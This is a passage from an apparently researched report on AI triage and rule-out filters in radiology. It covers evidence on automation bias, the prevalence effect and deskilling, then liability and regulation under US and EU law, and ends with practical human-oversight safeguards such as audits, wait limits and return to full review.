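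Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100, and three of those six cases contained at least one misleading score. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each misleading score. This second group had to confirm, before continuing, that the message was not evidence for or against the condition.

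The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so their filter could hide every wrong prediction, whereas a real one would let some through. They also hid a few correct predictions to imitate an imperfect filter. The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the filter selected for hiding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
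| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions present but not diagnosed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions present but not treated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Conditions absent but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions returned diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome chosen in advance, almost to its level without AI. An earlier version of the analysis showed the same pattern, with accuracy of 66% without AI, 56% with wrong predictions and 64% with the predictions hidden. Hiding the predictions also prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but missed treatments were as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Compared with no AI, clinicians who saw the deferral message left 35% more conditions untreated and 18% more undiagnosed. Only the increase in untreated conditions was statistically significant.

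These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for untreated conditions ran from 22% to 42% without AI and from 31% to 53% with deferral. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase, although clinicians did better in the later cases when the predictions were correct. The clinicians also knew that no real patient depended on their answers.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it was not such a hint. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily than the one without. The second explanation would not apply to a filter that withholds everything about a case. The paper cites an earlier experiment with such a filter, on a conservation task, in which deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

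Familiarity with decision-support tools may also help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

### Wrong "normal" labels

Ranking and rule-out systems may show clinicians a label such as "normal" or "low priority" instead of a deferral message. Automation bias could then lead clinicians to search the image less thoroughly, or to dismiss something suspicious they notice. AHRQ warns that a reliable system can make this worse, because clinicians who rarely encounter errors become less vigilant.

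*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested whether false "normal" labels on chest X-rays affect radiologists' judgement. Six radiologists read the same 90 X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw results they believed came from real software, but the researchers had made them up and labelled four of the cancers "normal".

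Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of those four cancers. With the false label, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented it. The experiment was very small, with only 20 readings of these cancers per session after the researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story. But an older study that the paper cites had a similar result. When detection software failed to mark a cancer on a mammogram, 21% of readers using the software found the cancer, compared with 46% of readers without the software.

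*Augmentation or erosion* describes a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The suggestions were always right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

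Experience seems to protect readers against false alarms better than against false reassurance. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), when the system in Dratsch's experiment wrongly downgraded a finding, radiologists at every level of experience were equally likely to be misled. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested false alarms in nine readers. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the software had marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. The contrast may arise because a reader can check a false alarm by looking at the marked spot, but must search the whole image to check a "normal" label.

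Real software can have a similar effect. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists double-read 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without AI and then at least six weeks later with a commercial system. With AI, individual readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to normal, and only 6 from normal to suspicious. Most of the 168 were correct, but 57 were for women who had cancer.

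After discussing their disagreements, the radiologists missed 39 cancers with AI that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Readers were more likely to drop a correct suspicion when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue. Some assessments would have changed on a second reading anyway, but chance alone is unlikely to produce so many more changes in one direction than in the other.

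None of these experiments tested the effect of a case's position on a worklist, which is a weaker hint than an explicit label. The normal tag in PRAIM is closer to real triage. Radiologists in that study read tagged examinations faster, though those images were probably also easier to read.

### Readers miss more when disease is rare

Even without a label, a filter changes how often a reader comes across disease. People searching for something find it less reliably when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a laboratory version of airport baggage screening in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did.

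Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect in radiologists at work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to a US hospital's ordinary screening list. With these included, about 1% of the mammograms on the list showed cancer. The hospital's 14 breast radiologists did not notice the additions, and they missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read the 100 mammograms in one sitting, so that half of what they read showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of these six, so those cancers were visible.

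The two settings differed in prevalence, but the radiologists also knew that the second was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge is unlikely to explain the result, because radiologists should, if anything, be more motivated when the patients seem real.

During normal screening, radiologists had already read the mammograms that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues later used, and had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 6 of the 379 healthy women. In the experiment, where half the women had cancer, the readers without AI recalled 81% of those with cancer and 124 of the healthy women. These readers lacked the earlier images and patient histories that the original radiologists had, which may explain some of the false alarms. But the pattern suggests that readers who expect more disease become more willing to call an image abnormal, so they find more cancers and also raise more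 false alarms.

### Flagged cases and the low-priority pile

A filter splits one list into two with different prevalences. The table shows how much prevalence changes in the earlier example of 10,000 scans and in two breast screening studies. The PRAIM figures include only cancers that screening found.

| | Prevalence in the whole list | In cases above the threshold | In cases below it |
|---|---|---|---|
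| Invented example | 1% | 8.8% | 0.06% |
| PRAIM | 0.62% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| San Francisco, threshold of 0.05 | 0.76% | 1.1% | 0.12% |

The prevalence effect should therefore make radiologists find more disease and raise more false alarms among flagged cases, and miss more disease in the low-priority pile. Total misses can still fall, because a good filter puts most diseased patients in the flagged group. Suppose a radiologist misses 20 of the 100 diseased patients when reading the invented list in mixed order. If sorting the list lowers the miss rate to 15% among the 95 flagged patients and doubles it to 40% among the other 5, the radiologist misses about 16.

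If 95 diseased patients are flagged and 5 are placed in the low-priority group, each percentage point gained among flagged cases offsets 19 points lost in the low-priority group. A gain offsets much less when the filter is weaker. The tuberculosis software in Yichang flagged 229 patients and left out 44, so one point gained would offset only about 5 lost.

Patients with disease still do worse if their scans are in the low-priority pile. The model has missed their disease, and the radiologist is more likely to miss it too, because the label suggests that the scan is normal and almost all the other scans in the pile are normal. A radiologist is a useful check on a model only if the two make different mistakes, and both effects make their mistakes more alike.

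The table also gives reason to doubt the San Francisco study's assumption that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they now miss among the mammograms they still read. One reason to expect this was that cancer would be more common in those mammograms, but at the stricter threshold prevalence would rise only from 0.76% to 1.1%. Evans and colleagues considered a larger rise, from 0.3% to 1%, too small to matter in their own experiment. The prevalence effect alone is therefore unlikely to improve detection that much.

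### Loss of skill

Clinicians may also get worse at work that software has taken over. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The software was on only some days, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it.

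The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed over those months could explain the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect, but the reason for the colonoscopy was not recorded in 37% of cases, so the researchers could not fully check whether the two groups of patients were comparable. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change.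 In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues later described their study as a source of hypotheses, not firm conclusions.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

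| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. But the confidence interval for experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23%, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. This study also lacked a group that never used AI, so it weakens the case that skill was lost but does not rule out a loss of skill.

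Both studies tested software that assists with every case, whereas a filter removes some cases from the radiologist's workload. A radiologist who reads mainly flagged scans gets more practice with disease and less with the normal variation that can resemble it. This could matter when the filter is unavailable or can't process a scan. In Aberdeen, the software couldn't process about one in ten of the mammograms it received. Trainees may lose more because they haven't yet acquired the skill. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out that when software moves an urgent scan to the top of the list, the alert deprives the trainee of the chance to read the scan without already knowing the answer.

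In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians who practise one task less may use their attention better elsewhere. They recommend that clinicians regularly work with the software switched off, and that performance be measured separately with and without it. Neither colonoscopy study tested whether regularly working without the software preserves skill.

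### Reading before seeing the label

Clinicians can limit automation bias by forming an opinion before they see the model's output. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes an experiment in which participants interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's decision and a map of the image areas behind it, and could change their answers. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

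Reading a case before seeing the AI's decision therefore does not prevent clinicians from abandoning a correct answer. It may still reduce the harm, but the experiment compared each person's first and final answers, so it doesn't show how they would have done if they had seen the AI's decision from the start. Recording the first answer does let a hospital count how often clinicians change a correct reading to a wrong one after seeing the AI's decision.

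Reading a scan before seeing its label also gives up some of the time that the label saves. The readers in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took an average of 13 seconds per mammogram with AI and 21 seconds without it. In a ranked list, the order reveals roughly how the model scored each scan, because a radiologist who reaches the bottom knows that the remaining scans had low scores. A hospital could hide this only by mixing some low-scoring scans in with the others, which would delay urgent ones.

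How the label is presented may matter too. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues told radiologists in some sessions that the hospital would keep the AI's result in the patient's file, and in another that it would delete it. When radiologists thought the result would be kept, they missed 33.0% of the cancers the AI had wrongly labelled normal. They missed 26.7% when they thought it would be deleted, a difference that could be due to chance. When the software also drew a box around suspicious areas on the X-rays it labelled abnormal, they missed 20.7% of the cancers it had labelled normal. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort that radiologists could spend on the other X-rays. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

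Explaining the model's reasoning has worked less well. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a randomised study in which biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 9 to 11 percentage points, and adding explanations did not prevent the drop.

### Adding known cases to the list

Psychologists have had little success in reducing the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Evidence on having two people search is mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of seven methods in an earlier set of experiments helped. That method interrupted the search with a burst of trials in which targets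 were common and people got feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues spread such trials through the task. Students looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the real targets without a significant rise in false alarms. In further experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the added targets resembled the real ones. It seemed to come from making targets feel more common, and not from the feedback alone.

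Hospitals could add known cancers to a worklist in the same way, and Evans and colleagues did so without radiologists noticing. But hospitals might need to add too many for this to be practical. The added displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% among the 8,915 scans that the filter set aside in the invented example, a hospital would have to add about 3,000 scans with disease for radiologists to read. Adding 85 would raise the share to 1%, the level at which radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues still missed 30% of cancers. It is also unclear whether added cases could replace a second reader, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over double reading.

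## Who is responsible for a missed finding

When several people could each prevent a harm, each may do less because they expect another to act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Without a filter, one radiologist typically opens a scan, reads it and signs the report. A filter divides that work among people who may never meet. The developer assumes that a clinician will check the model's results, while the clinician assumes that the filter would have flagged anything serious. The department that chose the threshold doesn't read cases and sees only totals of the filter's results.

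Clinicians catch many of a model's errors, and a good filter flags most serious disease, so it is usually reasonable to rely on either. Both safeguards fail when a diseased patient scores below the threshold and the scan therefore gets little or no checking.

### One lung cancer, three designs

Suppose a woman with a cough has a chest X-ray that shows a small tumour. A radiologist reading it carefully would notice the tumour, but the software gives the X-ray a low score. Roughly this happened to 22 patients in LungIMPACT, whose abnormal X-rays the software labelled normal.

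A patient who sues over a missed finding has to prove that the doctor or hospital owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general framework in the United States and Germany. The test for a breach is broadly what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances.

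If a hospital uses software only to rank its X-rays, a patient's X-ray may go to the back of the list, and a radiologist may find her tumour two weeks late. The radiologist, who read the X-rays in the order the software set, could have done little about the delay. The department could have chosen a lower threshold or a maximum wait, and the developer could perhaps have built a more sensitive model. The patient may blame nobody, because she is unlikely to learn that software moved her back. If she sued, the hospital would be the most likely defendant, but she would have to prove that the two-week delay made her illness worse. This is hard to prove for a cancer that often takes weeks to diagnose anyway, and easier for a bleed in the brain.

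If the software tags an X-ray "normal", a radiologist may look at it for fifteen seconds, overlook a tumour and sign the report. The radiologist had the last chance to find it and will probably get the blame. The department also contributed if it introduced the tag to speed up reading and planned its staffing around the faster pace. In court, though, the argument is likely to centre on the image. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who says that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained specialist should be excused for missing it.

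The radiologist could reply that the tag made the mistake more likely, and the experiments with false "normal" labels would support that. It is unsettled whether this defence would work. A court might excuse the radiologist because of the tag, or find that relying on it was negligent. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, calls the law on such errors ambiguous and says liability may be spread across clinicians, developers and healthcare organisations. For the UK and Ireland, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* noted in 2020 that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

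If the software reports the X-ray as normal by itself, no radiologist sees the tumour. The woman's family doctor receives a normal result and has little reason to question it. Only the developer and the people who approved the design and chose the threshold could have prevented the miss. They can argue, as a careless radiologist could not, that every threshold misses some diseased patients and that the hospital accepted a certain number of misses in advance to save reading time. If the software performed as its maker promised and the hospital used it as intended, it is unclear whether anyone was negligent, even though a radiologist would have found the tumour.

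A design of this kind is now on sale in Europe for breast screening. In September 2026 Vara, whose software Eisemann and colleagues studied in PRAIM, announced EU certification for a system that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The company says no other breast AI has such a certificate. At least one radiologist still reads all remaining mammograms, and national guidelines determine whether a screening programme can adopt the system. Vara's monitoring software tracks each site's equipment and daily results, and if they move outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every mammogram. The monitoring could detect that the filter has started to perform badly, but it would not identify a woman whose cancer was scored as normal.

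### Should the clinician answer for every output?

Most current frameworks have a clinician check and sign off what an AI system produces, according to Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims. There is a good case for this. A regulator can test whether a product works in general, and a hospital can test whether it works locally, but as *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) points out, much is left to the clinician in the room, who presumably knows the patient. Personal responsibility also gives an injured patient one person to hold to account, instead of three parties who blame each other.

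In the *BMJ* article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) object that the arrangement shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In their example, an endocrinologist sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. A doctor who overrides it has to document the decision and reassure the patient, and risks liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and cannot also be relied on to catch the errors of systems whose workings they cannot see.

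The endocrinologist at least has both the image and the flag. A radiologist working behind a filter may have neither.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gave this pattern its name after studying high-profile accidents with automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology. This can happen by accident or by intention.

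The radiologist who signed the report under a "normal" tag fits Elish's description of the moral crumple zone well. The case of the patient whose X-ray was ranked low fits it less well, because no clinician was close enough to the error to take the blame. But a rule holding clinicians responsible for every output, including those a filter hid, would also put radiologists who had never opened the X-ray in the crumple zone.

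According to a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a clinician's judgement protects patients only if the clinician understands the system, has time to assess its outputs, has authority to challenge them and has a practical way to intervene. A radiologist who reads a tagged X-ray has the authority and can intervene by writing a different report, but may lack the time and may not know how often the tag is wrong. If nobody reads the X-ray, no clinician has the time or the chance to intervene. In the *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that time pressure and automation bias often reduce review to a cursory approval, which reassures people more than it protects them.

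Defenders of personal duty can reply that weakening it would make matters worse, because the obvious remedy for diffusion of responsibility is to tell one person that nobody else will act. A radiologist who has to sign the report, and could be sued over it, has a reason to check the scan instead of relying on the triage tag. That reason would be weaker if the manufacturer carried all the blame.

Responsibility for patients plausibly makes clinicians more attentive, but earlier evidence suggests that this effect has limits. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues believed they were responsible for real patients, but still missed 30% of the added cancers. They might have missed more without that belief, but the study did not test this. Responsibility also cannot make clinicians attentive to scans they never see. Holding clinicians responsible makes most sense when they read a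 case with enough time to disagree with the software, and it leaves no one responsible for the threshold that decides which scans they see.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded settings. In the short term, Price says, hospitals and regulators should give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and support. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work without constant supervision. That would put more of the burden on whoever develops and approves them.

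Radiologists disagree about who is responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### How mock jurors judge a miss

In the United States, jurors often decide whether a doctor was negligent, so researchers have tested how AI affects their verdicts. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 adults read about two lawsuits. One involved a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other involved a radiologist who missed a chest abnormality in a patient who died after delayed treatment. The researchers randomly varied whether the case involved AI and what the AI had found.

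When the AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI. When the AI had missed it too, the radiologist was little better protected than with no AI, according to a summary of the result by the podcast Code & Cure. AI could therefore add considerably to a radiologist's liability but hardly reduce it. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour on a scan the AI tagged "normal", the tag may not persuade a jury to excuse the mistake.

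Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them less likely to side with the patient, according to 2 Minute Medicine. They were told either its false omission rate or its false discovery rate, the share of flags that are false. The false discovery rate matters because a flag that turned out to be right looks decisive in court. A juror who knew that there were 58 false alarms for every correct flag in Yichang might understand why a radiologist had dismissed a flag.

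AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* describes a follow-up in which the same research group tested a possible defence with 282 mock jurors. The radiologist missed a brain bleed in every version. In the versions with AI, the AI had correctly flagged the scan.

| How the radiologist worked | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| Saw the AI's flag first, then read the scan once | 74.7% |
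| Read the scan, saw the AI's flag, then read it again | 52.9% |

Jurors did not hold disagreement with the AI against a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the flag, even though the patient's bleed was missed either way. They seem to have been assessing whether the radiologist had exercised independent judgement. This defence requires extra reading time.

Other countries assign blame differently. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore gave the same scenario to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In it, an AI system recommended a chemotherapy dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

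When the AI had recommended standard care, all three groups judged a doctor who rejected the advice more harshly than one who accepted it. The average rating fell from 5.45 to 4.74 among Americans and from 6.03 to 5.31 among German physicians. When the AI had recommended non-standard care, doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it got similar ratings. The American results match those of the original experiment, which Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran with 2,000 adults and reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Rejecting advice that later proves right may look bad to both medical experts and lay people, though the scenario concerned a treatment and not a missed finding.

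These results suggest that fear of a lawsuit would make clinicians more reluctant to dismiss a flag. They could pay more attention to the software's opinion than to the image, and recalling more patients with false flags would leave less time for patients with low scores. But people who read a short description online may not decide as a jury does after hearing experts and deliberating. The experiments also involved radiologists who had read the scan, so they don't show how a jury would treat a hospital whose filter delayed the scan or left it unread.

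### What US triage software may claim

The FDA created the computer-aided triage (CADt) category in response to an application from Viz.ai, whose software it authorised in 2018. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) lists the risks the agency had identified. The software may fail to prioritise a scan that shows disease, and flagging one patient's scan may delay the review of others. Clinicians may also use the result to interpret the image, which is outside the software's intended purpose.

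This list applies to all three versions of the lung cancer case. A low rank is a risk the FDA foresaw and accepted. A radiologist who skims an X-ray because CADt software did not flag it is using the software in a way the FDA warned about. A hospital that left unflagged scans unread would be outside the CADt category, because CADt software may not remove cases from the queue. That would probably help a patient suing the hospital, but a court would still have to decide whether the hospital had been negligent.

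The FDA addresses every one of these risks by requiring the manufacturer to test and label its software. The manufacturer must show that the software provides effective triage and describe when it may fail. The regulation's example of effective triage is a shorter time to review for prioritised images. That measure would not capture longer waits for other images, and the regulation does not assign anyone at the hospital to watch for those delays.

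In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt triage software and other radiology AI from review before sale. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring products after sale. But guidance from January 2026 allows some software that produces risk scores to avoid device review, according to Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins*. Toro-Tobon and colleagues add that hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, and that these are often unregulated, as are many general-purpose language models in primary care. If such a tool misses a finding, the hospital may have no regulator's assessment to cite.

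The FDA has also begun to consider how to regulate devices built on generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a nonbinding paper the agency released in August. The FDA's paper proposes to judge risk by what a device does and the consequences of a wrong output, and it treats a function under continuous clinician supervision differently from one that acts alone. If supervised functions were regulated more lightly, developers would have a reason to name a clinician as supervisor even if that clinician had no time to supervise.

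### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The company must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

The article requires a person to review every output only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A filter that leaves scans unread could therefore comply if staff can monitor it and switch it off. Vara says its monitoring software provides the oversight that the Act will require. But the article also calls for people to be able to override the output "in any particular situation", as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and nobody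 can override a result they never see. How regulators will apply this to rule-out is unsettled.

Knowing about automation bias does little to protect a radiologist who has fifteen seconds per X-ray. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also finds that a duty to enable awareness of the bias would be hard to enforce.

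These duties do not bind medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, starts them on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital could therefore use an older filter for years without Article 14 applying to it. The rules may change again. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes a separate proposal to make the EU's medical device rules the main framework for AI in devices.

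### Product liability for software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) may do more to help a patient whose X-ray nobody read. Under the 1985 law it replaces, lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly includes software and AI systems, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

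The patient would have to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. Since she cannot inspect the model, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.

The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can shift liability onto a clinician. The manufacturer's liability to the patient is not reduced because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. If defective software tagged the X-ray "normal" and a radiologist then overlooked the tumour, the developer could not pay the patient less because of the radiologist's mistake, though it might try to recover part of the money under national law.

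The hardest question is what counts as a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Even a filter that works as designed misses some diseased patients. A court that compared the filter with the accuracy its manufacturer promised would not treat those misses as defects, but a court that compared it with a radiologist who would have seen the tumour might. The directive also covers only products, not medical care, so if the software was sound but the hospital set the threshold too high, the patient would normally have to prove negligence.

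## Designing human oversight of a filter

When no clinician reads a scan, the people who supervise the filter have to protect the patient. They choose its threshold, check a sample of its results, and stop it if it starts to fail. Unlike a radiologist, who decides whether one patient is ill, they have to estimate how many ill patients the filter is setting aside and notice if the number rises.

The table lists seven safeguards. The last column is based on 10,000 scans with one reader each. The filter rules out 36% of them, which saves 3,600 readings. That percentage comes from the stricter threshold in the San Francisco mammography study.

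| Safeguard | Trigger | Who acts | Failure it can catch | Readings returned to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Any change to the threshold, software or patients | One senior clinician | A threshold that nobody is watching | None |
| Local test | A new filter, version or scanner | Radiologists, who still read everything | Poor accuracy on local patients | 3,600 per test |
| Maximum wait | A low-ranked scan reaches a time limit | The radiologist on duty | A diseased patient stuck at the back of the list | None, but other patients wait longer |
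| Random re-reading | A random draw of 5% of discarded scans | A radiologist who doesn't know the score | A large rise in misses | 180 |
| Second look | The model is suspicious and the clinician is not | The same clinician or a colleague | Disease that a reader overlooked | 86 to 1,235 |
| Reports of misses | A patient with a cleared scan turns out to be ill | Whoever makes the diagnosis, then the owner | Individual misses, including diseases the software does not look for | A handful |
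| Return to full review | A monitored signal leaves its limits | Software or the owner, then every reader | A sudden change in the filter's behaviour | All 3,600 while it lasts |

### Before the filter goes live

The owner should have the authority to change the threshold or switch the filter off, and should write down how many misses the hospital expects. In the example, the filter would set aside about four cancers per 10,000 women, and radiologists would have caught two or three of them. If nobody is willing to sign a document stating that number, the hospital probably should not use the threshold.

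The owner also has to keep track of changes that other people make. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after a customer has accepted it, with less scrutiny than at the start. A software update, a new scanner or a decision to include younger patients can make an old test of the filter irrelevant.

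Testing locally in shadow mode requires no extra reading, because radiologists are already reading every scan, but the filter doesn't reduce their workload until the test ends. In a test of 10,000 scans, radiologists would read the 3,600 that the filter would have set aside. If they found no disease in those, the hospital could be 95% confident that radiologists would find disease in fewer than about 0.08% of the scans the filter sets aside. After launch, an audit of 5% of set-aside scans would need 20 times as many scans to collect the same evidence, so it makes sense to gather most of it before radiologists stop reading the scans the filter sets aside.

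### A limit on how long a scan can wait

A maximum wait protects patients whose scans the software ranks too low. An overdue scan is usually already at the front of the unflagged group, so the limit works only if the scan is then moved into the flagged group or ahead of it.

Reading overdue scans ahead of newly flagged ones makes flagged patients wait longer. If five overdue scans go first and each takes ten minutes to read, a patient with a suspected bleed waits another 50 minutes. Giving overdue scans the same priority as flagged ones does less harm.

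The limit should depend on the most urgent condition that the software could miss or does not look for, but it must also suit the department's workload. In the earlier example, where a radiologist can read 6 scans an hour and 4.8 arrive, about 7% of scans would wait more than two hours even without triage, so a two-hour limit would apply several times a day. If more scans arrive than the radiologist can read, nearly all the unflagged scans eventually reach the limit, and the department is back to reading roughly in order of arrival. A maximum wait doesn't add reading time, but counting the scans that reach it is an easy way to detect that the department is short of staff.

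### What 180 re-readings can detect

Re-reading 5% of the 3,600 discarded mammograms takes 180 readings and still spares radiologists the other 3,420. But breast cancer is so rare in a screening programme that 180 readings provide little information about how many cancers the filter misses. Even if the audit finds none, up to 1.7% of the discarded mammograms could still show cancer, or about 60 of the 3,600. A filter that discarded mammograms at random would miss fewer than half that many.

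The audit is better at catching large failures. If a software fault caused the filter to clear scans it could not process, and 3% of the cleared scans showed disease as a result, the audit would almost certainly find at least one scan showing disease. The audit is also more useful when disease is common. For a hospital where 45% of chest X-rays are abnormal, the pooled accuracy figures in the review by Vasilev and colleagues imply that nearly 2% of cleared X-rays would be abnormal. An audit of 180 cleared X-rays would find about three abnormal ones.

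The hospital should decide in advance what to do when an audit finds a miss. At the San Francisco rates, radiologists would find one or more cancers in about one audit in eight even if the filter was working as expected. They would find two or more in fewer than 1% of audits. A reasonable rule would be to investigate after one cancer and return to full review after two.

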